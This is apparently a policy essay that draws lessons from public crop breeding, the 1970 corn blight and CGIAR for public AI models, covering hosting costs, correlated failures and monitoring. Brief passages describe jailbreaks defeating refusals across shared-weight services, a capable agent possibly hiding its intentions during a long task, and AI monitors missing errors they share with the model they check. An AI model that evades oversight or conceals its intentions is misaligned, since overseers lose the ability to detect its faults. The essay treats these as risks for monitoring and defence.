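Companies needed legal protection before they would invest much in crops whose seed farmers could save. Fuglie and Toole (2014) report in *The Evolving Institutional Structure of Public and Private Agricultural Research* that universities bred almost every soybean variety grown by farmers in the United States before the Plant Variety Protection Act of 1970. The act gave breeders exclusive rights to sell their varieties, and by the 1990s companies released more than 80 percent of new soybean varieties. Patents also contributed to this shift,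 after the Supreme Court opened the way to patents on living things in 1980 and the Patent Office extended them to plants in 1985.

Britain went further and in 1987 sold the variety-breeding part of the public Plant Breeding Institute in Cambridge, together with the state company that marketed its seed, to Unilever for £66 million. The institute's more basic research stayed public and moved to Norwich. Unilever sold the business to Monsanto in 1998. British breeders could collect royalties on wheat seed, so a company had a reason to keep breeding wheat after the sale. A government that sold a cassava programme could not expect the buyer to keep breeding cassava, because farmers grow it from cuttings of their own plants.

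Companies also bought each other. Fuglie and Toole give these figures for the global market in crop seed and seed biotechnology:

| Year | Four largest companies' share of sales | Research spending as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 21% | 11.0% |
| 2000 | 33% | 15.0% |
| 2009 | 54% | 10.5% |

The four largest companies' share of the American maize seed market rose from 52 percent in 1988 to about 82 percent in the 2010s, according to Curry and Lorek. This concentration might benefit farmers if the companies spent their extra profit on research, but Fuglie and Toole see little sign of this, since research took about the same share of sales in 2009 as in 1994. Research as a share of sales is an imperfect measure, though, because it falls when a company raises its prices and keeps the same research budget.

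### Does public research displace private research?

A company may cut its own research if the government gives away something similar. Economists call this crowding out. Public research can also stimulate private spending by producing discoveries that companies then pay to develop. Economists usually test for these effects by comparing changes in public and private spending over time while allowing for other influences, such as crop prices. If private spending rises after public spending does, they count that as stimulation. This method can mislead because a third factor can raise both, and because public breeders often leave a crop once companies have moved in.

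Canola, a rapeseed bred for edible oil, is a good case because Canada began with a small public programme and ended with a large private industry. In 1970 Canada spent $18 million on canola research, 83 percent of it public. By 1999 it spent $149 million, 70 percent of it private. Public spending rose from about $15 million to $45 million over that period, while private spending rose from about $3 million to $104 million.

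Malla and Gray (2000), in *An Analytical and Empirical Analysis of the Private Biotech R&D Incentives*, used this history to test a model of competing seed companies. They separated basic research, which makes later breeding more productive, from applied research, which produces varieties. A 1 percent rise in public basic research went with a rise of about 0.22 percent in private applied research. Because public basic spending was only 24 percent as large as private applied spending, the effect of one extra public dollar was:

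extra private spending = 0.22 / 0.24 ≈ $0.90

A 1 percent rise in public applied research was followed by a rise of up to 0.28 percent in private research after one year and a fall of 0.07 to 0.14 percent after five years. The early rise may have come from a government scheme that matched private research money, in which case the public spending was partly a response to the companies' plans. When the analysis included both delays, the early rise was larger than the later fall, so the data do not show that applied public breeding reduced private research overall.

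These numbers come from yearly data on one crop in one country, with at most a few dozen observations. The results for applied research are especially uncertain. In the weakest version, a pattern that strong would appear about one time in five even if public applied research had no effect. The later paper *Spillovers and Crowding Effects in a Mixed Biotech Industry* used data on companies' revenues and found that public spending on both basic and applied research stimulated private canola research, while each company's research tended to displace that of other companies.

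In the model behind Malla and Gray's canola study, if a public variety and a private one are interchangeable, each extra public breeding trial replaces one private trial. The more the two varieties differ, the less private research the public trial displaces. Fuglie and Toole similarly advise governments to move public money out of a line of research as companies become able to earn more from it.

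The reasoning from canola applies to AI, though the figures don't. A public dataset, training method or set of test questions lowers other developers' costs and is unlikely to displace much of their work. But a free public chatbot that closely resembles what a local start-up sells could put the start-up out of business. Before offering such a service, a public programme should check whether anyone already sells it to the same users at a price they can afford.

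### Who runs a public model

Model weights need no seed growers, because anyone can copy the file. Models more often lack a host to run them on expensive chips and answer users' requests. Research teams seldom do this themselves. *How Public AI delivers sovereign LLM inference on AWS and Intel*, by Jourdan, Bailón Humpert and colleagues, describes how a team usually publishes the weights and a paper, then starts its next project, while the businesses and public bodies that want to use the model still need somewhere to run it.

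Commercial hosts will serve a popular open model, since they can charge for each request. A model for a small language may get too few requests to cover the cost of a server, which is about the same whether the server is busy or idle. A machine with eight chips might cost $14,000 a month. That is 1.4 cents per request at a million requests a month but $14 per request at a thousand, which no school or village clinic would pay.

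The Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit service, tries to solve this by pooling models and computing power. It opened in September 2025, on the day Apertus came out. It offers a chat website for the public and an interface that programmers can build into their own software. The system checks each request against safety rules and sends it to one of several computing centres. Donors of computing time include AWS (Amazon's cloud division), CSCS, and public computing centres in Australia and Germany. The Utility also hosts EuroLLM and Spain's ALIA models, so that each national team does not have to build its own service.

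For its launch, the Utility budgeted about $124,000 in donated credits to run three machines in Zurich, with eight chips each, for three months (Jourdan, 2026, *Behind the scenes*). It aimed to serve 2,500 people at once. At that rate, a year of hosting would cost $496,000, nearly as much as the $550,000 reported for developing Latam-GPT. The actual cost was lower because the credits lasted much longer than planned, partly because the team grouped requests efficiently and sent some to cheaper processors.

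The plan also gives a rough idea of what a national service would cost. If each user is active for half an hour a day and peak traffic is four times the average, a system for 2,500 simultaneous users can serve 30,000 people a day. The service would then cost about $1.40 a month per daily user, or $16.5 million a year for a million daily users, before any savings from scale. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Rewiring Democracy Now*, put the computing cost of developing the first Apertus at $36 million to $100 million at commercial prices. On these assumptions, the total cost of hosting a million daily users would exceed that development cost within about two to six years.

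Usage figures for the Utility are limited. Public AI, the organisation behind it, reported more than 15,000 users and 300 developers in the first week. Notes from a team meeting that November, *meeting 2025-11-10* (2025), record 1,534 active users, with a caveat that the number is not very reliable. By mid-2026, according to Jourdan and colleagues, thousands of people were using the service every day. One of the authors founded Public AI and two others work for AWS, which supplies the computers. The figures measure different things, so they don't show whether use has grown or fallen since the launch.

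A member of the Apertus team told the Swiss software company ti&m that they cannot completely track the model's use either, because it is open source. A hosted service could provide better figures, such as how many people return after a month and which languages they write in, without storing anyone's conversations.

The separate service for Swiss researchers, which CSCS launched in July 2026, is open to all the centre's users. CSCS deducts the computing time for each request from the allocation of the user's research project. A chemist who has the model summarise 10,000 papers will therefore have less time left for simulations, and has a reason to check that the summaries are worth the computing time. CSCS gave no usage figures at the launch.

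The Utility is free to the public because companies and computing centres pay for it. That funding is too weak for a hospital or a court to rely on, since any donor can stop paying. Sanders and Schneier report that the Utility is considering advertising, charges for heavy use and paid subscriptions. Charging heavy users seems best, because advertising would reward the service for holding people's attention. A government could buy computing time for people who cannot pay, much as African governments subsidise maize seed. It could let a clinic spend the subsidy with any approved host, so that the public service has to compete for it.

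### Two very unequal budgets

Public breeders have worked beside much richer companies for decades. In 2010 companies invested an estimated $1.6 billion in maize research, while CIMMYT invested about $28 million. The gap in AI is far wider. *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Current AI, a non-profit fund that France started with €100 million, has more than $400 million in commitments and hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending totalling about $740 billion for 2026 alone, based on Fortune's figures from October of that year.

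| | Public or non-profit side | Companies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize, 2010 | $28 million, CIMMYT's research | $1.6 billion, research | 57 to 1 |
| AI, 2026 | $500 million a year, if Current AI meets its target | $740 billion, capital spending | About 1,500 to 1 |

The AI comparison is much rougher than the one for maize. The companies' money buys data centres that also run online shops, office software and other firms' websites, and the buildings will last for years. Current AI's funding is partly private, with contributions from Google DeepMind and Salesforce, and it leaves out the national supercomputers on which public teams train their models. OpenEuroLLM alone has access to more than 10 million GPU-hours on four European systems, according to Tan and colleagues. The maize figures also leave out national programmes and CGIAR's maize work in West Africa. Better accounting would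 change both ratios, but public AI funding would still be far below the companies' spending.

CIMMYT was useful despite its small budget because it mostly did work that private seed companies did not. Those companies earned their money from farmers who could pay for seed every year, and few wanted to work in the places where CIMMYT bred crops for drought and poor soils. Its free lines also saved small companies the cost of starting from scratch. A public AI programme with a small budget should look for similar gaps left by private firms.

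### Should a public programme try to match the leaders?

Publicly supported teams have sometimes kept up with the leading developers. LAION, a non-profit research group, used public supercomputers in Europe to train open models that connect text with images or sound. Tan and colleagues write that such models matched or beat similar ones from closed laboratories when they came out. Image search and sorting software, for example, can use the open models to measure how well a caption fits an image.

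Large language models have been much harder. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, told Swissinfo that the model's first version was about two years behind the best American models when it appeared. That version scored 69.6 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against more than 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5, according to Sanders and Schneier. Singapore's SEA-LION team trained its earliest models from scratch but later adapted models from Google and Alibaba instead. The change gave users a better model, but the team no longer knew exactly what had gone into it.

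A public model would have to catch up with private models repeatedly. Almost eleven months passed between the releases of Apertus 1.0 and 1.5. If a public model matched the best private one at each release, and releases came eleven months apart, it would still be more than five months behind on average, assuming that private models improve steadily.

Some governments may decide that a public frontier model is worth the cost. It would let independent scientists study the most capable kind of system, and its developers would have no shareholders pressing them to release it before the safety tests were finished. But a ministry that has promised to match the leading companies may press them just as hard, so it should judge the programme partly on whether it delays a release when the tests require it. The programme is failing if its gap to the best private models, measured in months, widens over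 two releases in a row, or if officials who can choose either model keep choosing the private one for ordinary work. In either case, the government should stop paying for ever larger training runs and spend the money on work that companies leave undone.

### Parts, neglected users and a yardstick

A cheaper aim is to supply parts that other developers build into their own products, as CIMMYT does with inbred lines. Tan and colleagues compare monthly downloads of several open models in January 2026:

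| Model | Developer | Downloads a month |
|---|---|---|
| CLAP, which connects sound with text | LAION, using public supercomputers | 14 million |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 6 million |
| Pythia | EleutherAI, a non-profit | 900,000 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit | 170,000 |

These download counts don't measure the number of users, because software can download the same file many times. But the most downloaded model on the list is a specialised component that developers build into larger systems, while the non-profits' general language models have far fewer downloads than Meta's. A public team may do better to build a good speech recogniser for Quechua or a safety filter that works in Romansh than another general assistant.

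Apertus has had some success as a component of other systems. Current AI chose it for an experimental chatbot, Alpha Chat, which it built in seven weeks with outside contributors, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*. Researchers at EPFL have also used Apertus in an open framework for medical models. These are early signs, and neither project shows that a small company can sustain a business based on the model.

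Public AI teams must compete with free models from private companies, a problem CIMMYT mostly did not have. Seed companies kept their best inbred lines to themselves, so a small company had few other places to get good ones for free. A small AI company can download strong models from Meta or Alibaba at no charge. A public model therefore needs some other advantage, such as documented training data, a licence that will not change or skill in a neglected language. It would be a warning sign if developers who started with the public model switched to a company's model for their next version. The programme should also check who benefits, because if large companies use its models and no new small companies appear, it is mostly saving the large companies money.

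The crop breeding precedent most strongly supports publicly funding AI models for users whom companies neglect, because companies can only keep serving customers who pay. Seed World's article argues that private breeding works for maize and vegetables, but that seed of beans, cassava or sweet potato rarely earns enough to cover the cost of breeding. For AI, the remedy depends on why a group is neglected. If the models are bad at its language, better training data may be enough, and companies may then start to serve it. If people cannot afford the service or have no reliable internet connection, a better model won't help them much.

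Ticino's use of Apertus for its migration papers suits the model, which is strong at translation. But the canton's officials are not poor, and an AI programme meant for remote villages can easily end up serving well-equipped offices instead. A programme for neglected users should survey a random sample of the people it was meant for, including those who have never used it. It is failing if most of its users already had a good commercial assistant, or if the intended users try it once and go back to asking a neighbour.

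A public model can also serve as a basis for comparison, even for people who never use it. Scientists can study how training data affects its behaviour, then test whether private models behave the same way. Tan and colleagues propose that governments require access for auditors as a condition of public funding, with every version kept for later checks. Buyers can use the public model as a benchmark in tenders. If a company wants ten times the price for translating official letters, it should have to show that its translations are better on letters the buyer has chosen. If a public host publishes its full costs, including donated computing time, a ministry can also estimate a fair price per request.

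The model used as a yardstick does not have to be the best, but it has to be similar enough to the others for a useful comparison. The Zurich agency Liip tested Apertus in a search tool for city information and looked mainly at whether the sources supported every part of an answer. Version 1.5 still did worse than commercial models on this, but the search software partly caused one wrong answer about Zurich's population by picking an outdated source. Liip could distinguish the search error from the model's error because it could examine each step.

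Safety research needs a public model closer in capability to the leading private ones. Researchers may learn from a weak model how a refusal works inside the network, but not whether a much stronger agent would hide its intentions during a long task. If faults found in leading private models repeatedly fail to appear in the public one, researchers can no longer use it to judge the safety of the private models. Training a public model that is capable enough could cost nearly as much as training one that matches the leaders. Most governments would do better to fund independent researchers and require private developers to give them access to their models.

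## Watching for failure after release

A crop variety or an AI model can pass every test before release and fail years later because its surroundings have changed. In 1970 southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, destroyed about 15 percent of the American corn crop. The fungus had been a minor pest for decades, and seed companies had been selling the type of hybrid that proved vulnerable to it since the early 1960s.

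### A shortcut in making hybrid seed

To make hybrid seed, a company grows two inbred lines side by side and lets one pollinate the other. The line that bears the seed must not pollinate itself, so seed companies used to pay workers to pull off its tassels, the male flowers at the top of the plant.

*Cytoplasmic sterility in corn* reports that P. C. Mangelsdorf of the Texas Agricultural Experiment Station, a public body, found maize plants with sterile pollen in the mid-1930s. The sterility came from the cytoplasm, the part of a cell outside the nucleus, which a maize plant inherits only from its mother. Breeders could therefore cross almost any inbred line onto a sterile mother, repeat the cross for several generations, and get much the same line in sterile form, so nobody had to remove its tassels. The line used as the father carried genes that restored fertility, so the farmer's plants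 made pollen normally.

Breeders knew of several sources of sterility. Shike's *When the Corn Died* explains that companies preferred the Texas one because it did not break down in hot weather. Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem* reports that by 1970 an estimated 85 to 90 percent of American maize had Texas male-sterile cytoplasm. The hybrids had different brand names and different nuclear genes, but a farmer who planted three brands to spread the risk had probably planted the same cytoplasm in all three.

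### The warnings

The first warnings came from the Philippines. Two breeders there reported in 1962 and 1965 that the leaf blight fungus had been damaging some of their hybrids since 1957. These hybrids had American parents with Texas cytoplasm, according to Jack Doyle's *Corn Disease Panics Stock Market, U.S. President* (2001), a chapter reposted from a 1985 book critical of agricultural biotechnology. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, writes that the new form of the fungus was discovered there in 1961. By 1963 Villareal had written a master's thesis in the Philippines on whether the cytoplasm made maize more susceptible.

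Two Americans followed up the reports. In 1963, Art Hooker, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, tested the same inbred lines with and without Texas cytoplasm and found no difference. But he had not used the new form of the fungus and did not publish the result. Donald Duvick of Pioneer, the largest hybrid maize company, wrote in 1965 that he knew of no such difference in the United States and suggested that Philippine conditions had weakened the plants. This explanation was reasonable, but checking it required a test with the Philippine fungus.

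Another warning came from Wisconsin, where a different fungus was causing yellow leaf blight. Gayle Worf and Deane Arny planted inbred lines that differed only in their cytoplasm, and only those with Texas cytoplasm were susceptible. Worf recalls presenting this result to seed producers in the autumn of 1968 and suggesting that they return to normal cytoplasm for vulnerable sites. The main distributor of inbred seed stood up and asked, "Young man, do you know what you are saying?" Worf wrote this account from memory half a century later, in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025).

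### The epidemic of 1970

The new form of the fungus, race T, makes a toxin that harms plants with Texas cytoplasm. Scattered fields in the Midwest showed symptoms in 1969. Hooker's team isolated race T that September, but the seed for 1970 was already in storage.

In February 1970 growers reported the disease in southern Florida. The weather was unusually warm and wet, the fungus produced a new generation about every ten days, and the wind carried its spores north. By late August the disease had reached Minnesota and Ontario. Hooker's paper warning that the cytoplasm of American maize was "essentially uniform" came out that month.

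In July the US Department of Agriculture forecast a harvest of 83.1 bushels an acre, but by December it put the actual harvest at 71.7, which was 14 percent lower. Bauer gives a loss of about 700 million bushels from a forecast total of 4.8 billion. Drought in the western Corn Belt caused some of the loss, while good weather in the northern states hid part of the damage from blight. The usual estimate of a 15 percent loss is therefore approximate, though Shike's 25 percent looks too high. The loss was worth about $1 billion at the time. Americans had enough grain in reserve to avoid shortages, but a similar failure would have been a disaster in Guatemala or Kenya, where people got half their calories from maize.

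Seed companies grew emergency seed over the winter in Mexico, Hawaii and Argentina. Doyle reports that there was enough new resistant seed for 23 percent of the 1971 crop. Shike says there was enough for about half, including partly resistant seed. Companies also sold blends of resistant and susceptible seed, and Shike notes that farmers received new hybrids without the usual lengthy testing.

The fungus survived the winter and appeared earlier in the Corn Belt than it had the year before, but yields in 1971 were the highest on record. Bauer attributes this mainly to the weather. Farmers planted early in a warm, dry spring, and a cool spell from mid-July held the disease back until most of the crop was nearly mature. By 1972 seed companies had gone back to removing tassels, and there was enough resistant seed for everyone. Researchers had found the cause quickly, but the companies also needed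 luck with the weather to have time to change their seed.

### Was uniformity the cause?

*Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops*, published by the National Academy of Sciences in August 1972, reported that American maize plants had become "as alike as identical twins" and that most other major crops were also uniform and vulnerable. In 1969 six inbred lines accounted for 71 percent of the American maize area, and two varieties accounted for 96 percent of the pea area.

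The study made at least one good prediction, that the genetic base of dry beans was dangerously narrow. Adams, who co-wrote it, later combined the genetic similarity of bean varieties with the area planted to each, and concluded that pinto beans faced the highest risk. A rust epidemic then struck Colorado and Wyoming, the two states this method had ranked as most exposed, and cut pinto yields there by 25 to 50 percent in 1981 and 1982. The National Academies' *Genetic Vulnerability and Crop Diversity*, a 1993 follow-up, reports that most growers kept planting susceptible beans until the epidemic arrived.

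In *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, Balint-Kurti and Pataky (2024) call the epidemic an unusual and unlucky result of a useful technology rather than a grievous error by breeders, and they credit public researchers with ending it. Earlier critics judged the public system more harshly. According to *Hybrid Seeds in History and Historiography*, the sociologist Jack Kloppenburg blamed its "subordination to private enterprise" for endangering the harvest.

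The reassessment is right that uniformity in general is too broad an explanation. American chestnut trees were genetically varied, but a single fungus nearly wiped them out because they were all susceptible to it. Maize hybrids also differed in many of their genes, but nearly all of them shared one component that made them susceptible to the same fungus.

"Unlucky" is more doubtful. Nobody could have predicted that race T would arrive in a wet year, but the industry had chosen to put one cytoplasm into at least 85 percent of the crop, and it had heard warnings about it. If 85 percent of the crop was exposed and the country lost 15 percent, exposed fields lost about 18 percent on average. At the same loss per field, the country would have lost 9 percent if only half the crop had been exposed. The loss would probably have been even lower, because more spores would have landed on resistant plants.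 Removing tassels from half the seed crop would have cost money every year, as insurance does.

Other countries learned slowly from the American epidemic. *Recent advances in the population biology and management* reports that South African breeders withdrew Texas cytoplasm after their own outbreak in 1974.

### Maintenance breeding

Even a well-chosen source of resistance can stop working because the pest evolves. The plant's genes still protect it from the old form of the pest, but not from the new one. Breeders therefore spend part of their time on maintenance breeding, replacing lost resistance just to keep yields from falling.

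IRRI had to keep breeding new rice varieties to resist the brown planthopper, an insect that sucks sap and spreads viruses. IR26 carried one resistance gene. When planthoppers adapted to it, IRRI released IR36 and IR42 with a second gene, and later IR56 and IR60 with a third. Each release brought some relief, but the insects adapted again. Indonesia did better by also rotating varieties, monitoring the insects and coordinating planting dates.

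A breeder can make it harder for a fungus to adapt by putting several resistance genes into one variety. Suppose one spore in a million can overcome gene A and one in a million can overcome gene B. If the two abilities arise independently, only one spore in a trillion can overcome both. The benefit shrinks if neighbouring farmers grow varieties with only A or only B, since the fungus can then overcome the genes one at a time.

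Stem rust can destroy a wheat crop within weeks. Combinations of resistance genes helped prevent a widespread epidemic in the United States after the late 1950s. In 1998 scientists in Uganda found a race of the fungus, which became known as Ug99, that overcame Sr31, a resistance gene breeders had used around the world. *The Emergence of Ug99 Races of the Stem Rust Fungus Is a Threat to World Wheat Production* (Singh, Hodson and colleagues, 2011) estimated that 90 percent of the world's wheat varieties were susceptible. By then the Ug99 family had seven known races and had spread as far as South Africa and Iran.

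Norman Borlaug warned about Ug99, a race of wheat stem rust, in 2005, and research centres, governments and donors set up what became the Borlaug Global Rust Initiative. Survey teams visit fields, record how badly each variety is infected and send samples to laboratories that identify the race. Breeders from many countries send wheat lines to nurseries in Kenya and Ethiopia, where Ug99 is already present, to see which survive. Nobody ran similar trials of American maize in the Philippines in the 1960s.

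Watching for one race of stem rust, Ug99, was not enough, however. Ethiopian farmers had widely adopted Digalu, a wheat that resisted Ug99, but in the 2013–14 season stem rust destroyed almost the whole crop in the worst Digalu fields. Olivera and colleagues (2015) identified a different race as the main cause.

New varieties also help only once farmers plant them. In the United States a successful variety stays in wide use for about seven years, but elsewhere it can last much longer. India released the wheat Sonalika in 1967 and later took it off the recommended list because it had become susceptible to leaf rust. In 1983 it still covered 30 percent of India's wheat land, and the next year it covered 67 percent of Bangladesh's. The National Academies explain that farmers kept it because it ripened early enough to leave time for another crop and buyers liked the colour of its grain.

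### Many services on one model

A model's refusals can stop working much as a plant's resistance can. The weights do not change, but somebody finds a jailbreak, text that gets the model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. Once that text is online, it will probably work on every service that runs the same weights. These services can also share ordinary faults. If a model misreads a new tax form, every town that uses the model may give residents the same wrong advice.

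If a hundred public services each have a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day, an average of one will fail per day, whether they fail independently or all run on the same model. But services that share a model are more likely to fail on the same day.

| | Independent services | One identical model |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures a day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with no failure | 37 in 100 | 99 in 100 |
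| Days with more than five failures | About 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 100 |
| Days when all hundred fail | Practically never | 1 in 100 |

If the government keeps enough spare staff to cover five failed services, independent services will need more staff than that about once in five years. Identical services will need more about once in a hundred days, when all 100 fail together and 95 are left without cover.

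Real services fall somewhere in between, because two towns can use the same weights with different documents and instructions. For *n* services that each fail with probability *p*, and a correlation ρ between any two, the standard deviation of the number of failures is:

√( n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ] )

In this example it is 1.0 when the services are independent and 3.3 when the correlation is 0.1. A weak correlation among many services can therefore matter more than a strong one between two.

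There is still a good argument for sharing a model. A single team can maintain it better than a hundred towns could maintain their own, and one repair helps everyone. If that cut the daily chance of failure from 1 percent to 0.2 percent, all hundred services would fail together about once in 500 days. That averages one service failure every five days, compared with one a day if each town ran its own model. This would be a good trade for a service that answers questions about library hours, but it would be acceptable for one that helps route ambulances only if the dispatchers can work without it.

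Using models from different developers protects against shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, made more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

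*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend, with models' mistakes growing more similar as their capabilities rose. AI judges also gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. A programme that uses a second model to monitor the first should therefore choose a dissimilar one, and have people check a sample of what the second model approves. Both papers used standard tests, so a town would still need to measure how its own services fail.

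Public models also share ancestors. Latam-GPT, AgriLLM and the Basque model Latxa have different sponsors, but all three come from Meta's Llama 3 family. Further training may have removed some inherited faults, but a ministry should not treat any two of them as independent backups until it has tested them together.

The ministry can test whether the two models' errors are independent by giving the backup only the requests that the main model got wrong. Suppose the main model gets 2 percent of all requests wrong and the backup 3 percent. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.06 percent of requests. If the backup fails on 40 percent of the requests that the main model got wrong, both are wrong on 0.8 percent of all requests, about thirteen times as many.

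### What a programme needs after release

The National Academies recommended that crop scientists monitor how much land each major variety covers, how pests are evolving, and how genetically similar the main varieties are. By then, the US Department of Agriculture had stopped collecting the data on area, and seed companies kept their sales figures private. A public model programme will have similar gaps in its data unless it pays for monitoring from the start. The arrangements proposed below are based on the crop cases.

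Incident reports should be easy to file and open to anyone, including users abroad. The programme also has to test each report under the conditions in which the fault appeared. Hooker missed the danger in 1963 because the test did not use the fungus that the Philippine breeders had seen. Similarly, if a nurse gets a dangerous answer in Quechua from an older compressed version, an engineer who tests the complaint in English on the newest version may find nothing wrong. The report should therefore record the version, the settings and the exact text, with personal details removed. The programme should also publish failed attempts to reproduce a fault, including what the engineer tried.

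The people who receive the reports should not be the ones who promote the model. The Wisconsin seed producers had a commercial reason to dislike what Worf told them, and a ministry that has just launched a national assistant may not want to hear about its faults either. An outside safety institute could receive copies of all serious reports and have the right to publish them.

With a register of dependent services, the programme knows whom to warn. For each service, the register should list the model version, the purpose, the approximate number of users, a contact who can act at night, and the fallback. It should also list any other models that went into the service, since services may share a part that is hidden, as the cytoplasm was. A government can require its own agencies and grant holders to register. Since it cannot force everyone who downloads the weights to do so, it can offer early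 notice of faults to those who register. When a programme finds a new jailbreak, it could tell registered services first and publish the details after they have had time to add a filter.

Every important service needs a fallback that somebody has tried. In Ticino, for example, the migration office could spend one morning every three months translating its papers with another model or with human translators. The drill would show whether staff still have the passwords and whether the other system can read their files. The fallback also needs enough capacity for all the agencies that may need it at once. If fifty agencies name the same backup host and it can take on only ten of them at a time, the other forty would have no fallback.

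A programme needs to set aside money for updates before anything goes wrong. The computing may take little of it, as the charter training for the smaller Apertus took only two hours. Testing can cost more, because an update that improves the model in one language may make it worse in another. In an emergency, a programme may have to release a fix after a short test, as seed companies did in 1971. It should then finish the full tests while the fix is in use, and keep the previous version available to services that the fix makes worse.

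When it releases a model, the programme should also announce the date when repairs will end. Two years might be reasonable for a small language model. The replacement should be ready at least six months before that date so that a clinic can compare the two on its own work. Judging by Sonalika, some users will stay with the old version anyway, perhaps because it is faster or fits their software. The programme should ask them why, because they may have found a fault in the new version that the benchmarks missed.

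### Copies that nobody can reach

A public programme cannot recall weights that people have copied, and copies that nobody updates will keep their faults. The programme can still remove the files from its own website, ask other hosts to do the same, and warn every service on the register.

How well a warning can substitute for a recall depends on who holds copies of the model. If a model gives bad advice about medicines, most hospitals will want the repaired version once they hear about the fault, so a warning achieves much of what a recall would. But people who use a model to write malicious software have no reason to install a version that refuses to help them.

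If a public frontier model stays on its operator's servers, the operator can repair it for every user in one night, but every service that uses it depends on that operator. Switching off the model to stop a dangerous fault would shut down all those services at once, so the operator might hesitate when it needs to act quickly. Before such a model goes into wide use, the programme should rehearse a complete shutdown with the services that depend on it. It should also delay adding new services until the existing ones can run for a day without the model.

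## Governing and funding the work over decades

Replacing lost resistance in a crop and repairing faults in a model both cost money every year, long after the ministers who launched the programme have left office. CGIAR has raised money for the crop work since 1971, and for most of that time its members have argued about who should control it.

### Donors, centres and scientists

McCalla (2014), in *CGIAR Reform—Why So Difficult?*, traces CGIAR's original design to three principles: independent centres, independent donors and independent scientific advice. Each centre was a separate legal body with its own board and director. Once a year the donors met the centres, heard from a committee of scientists, and chose what to fund. CGIAR was only the forum where they met. Its chair could set the agenda and declare a consensus among members, but could not give orders to the centres.

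McCalla, an agricultural economist, admires this arrangement. Aid agencies usually pay for short projects, but breeding takes decades. CGIAR's founders got the agencies to support permanent institutes without letting aid officials hire the scientists or set the research agenda. The arrangement depended on long commitments of unrestricted money from the World Bank and USAID, the American aid agency, which at times covered 35 percent of the system's costs. Somebody has to pay for the laboratories and staff between projects, and McCalla knows of no good research organisation that has lasted on short project grants alone.

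### From flexible money to short projects

Derek Byerlee and Greg Edmeades, in their chapter of the volume edited by Curry and Lorek, credit stable, largely unrestricted funding for CIMMYT's freedom to start work on drought-tolerant maize when the payoff was uncertain. In the 1970s most breeders in the CGIAR centres believed that a variety bred for high yields on good land would also do well on poor land. CIMMYT's maize physiologists doubted this and began selecting a lowland tropical maize, Tuxpeño, under controlled drought. In 1987 they started doing the same on soil short of nitrogen. By 1995 the methods were ready for routine use in Africa, and they led to many of the stress-tolerant varieties that African farmers grow now.

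Short grants would have made decades-long breeding work much harder. A 21-year project funded by three-year grants has to win six renewals. If each renewal has an 80 percent chance of success, the project has a 26 percent chance of being funded to the end.

Foreign aid for agriculture fell sharply after the Cold War, and CIMMYT cut its maize budget and staff by almost half in the 1990s. After food prices jumped in 2007 and 2008, donors doubled their spending on international crop research but tied most of it to particular projects. According to McCalla, CGIAR's funding rose from $450 million in 2006 to just over $650 million in 2010, while the unrestricted share fell from 42 to 34 percent. Unrestricted money therefore grew by about 17 percent and tied money by about 64 percent. Byerlee and Edmeades fear that scientists on tied grants have too little time for the kind of research that produced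 drought-tolerant maize.

Tied grants are useful for delivering something that already works, though. The Gates Foundation's projects, for example, helped turn CIMMYT's drought methods into varieties and seed. Flexible money is better suited to research whose result nobody can predict, but a donor who gives it is trusting the centre to stop its own failures, which centres do not always do. A long commitment can also be tied to the wrong aim, as when the United Nations Development Programme kept paying for quality protein maize after nutritionists had changed their minds.

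### Reform after reform

By the late 1980s CGIAR's centres overlapped and competed for the same donors. McCalla counts seven attempts to restructure the system between 1988 and 2011. In most of them the members left the centres alone and added new structures. By 2011 there were fifteen centres, about as many research programmes running across them, a consortium with its own board and chief executive, and a fund with its own council. McCalla blames the donors and the World Bank for avoiding a fight with the centres. New chairs also kept hoping that reorganising the top would bring in more money.

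The centres could block almost anything that affected them. In 2003 CIMMYT and IRRI asked the Rockefeller Foundation to study closer cooperation, and its review recommended a single board as the first step to a merger. CIMMYT's board agreed. IRRI's board, whose membership had since changed, refused, and the two centres settled for sharing one board member. Donors closed one centre, ISNAR, which advised national programmes, but only by squeezing its budget. The closure took two years, and McCalla thinks the bitterness it caused made later reforms harder.

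In late 2019 CGIAR's members agreed on One CGIAR, the most ambitious plan so far. CGIAR (2020) promised a single mission, unified management and more pooled funding. Three managing directors would run research groups spanning the centres, although each centre kept its legal independence. Early in 2021 three of the fifteen centres were still undecided about joining, according to the economist Uma Lele's *Moving towards “One CGIAR”* (Rural 21, 2021). Lele also thought that independent scientific advice had become secondary to the donors' wish for projects with quick results.

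The plan changed after a review in 2023. CGIAR replaced the word "unified" with "integrated" and began sorting its functions into those to merge, those to coordinate and those to leave with the centres, according to its *Update on the implementation of the Integrated Governance Arrangements* (2024). CGIAR announced that its council of funders and countries had approved a new eighteen-member board in June 2026. Twelve members chair the boards of individual centres and six are independent, so the centres hold two-thirds of the seats even after twenty-five years of attempts to centralise the system.

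The new members are supposed to act for the whole partnership rather than their own centres. One centre, the forestry group now called the Landscape Alliance, had yet to take its seat, and the council urged it to do so, according to CGIAR's *Chair's Summary* (2026). Merckx warned of "reform fatigue" in *Report from the Integrated Partnership Board Chair to the System Council* (2026).

Lynam, Byerlee and Moock (2024) point out in *The organizational challenge of international agricultural research* that large research programmes are cheaper to run together, but farm technology has to suit particular places. A central office can stop two centres from building the same laboratory, but it is badly placed to choose a bean variety for Guatemala. They conclude that the successive reforms were only partly successful.

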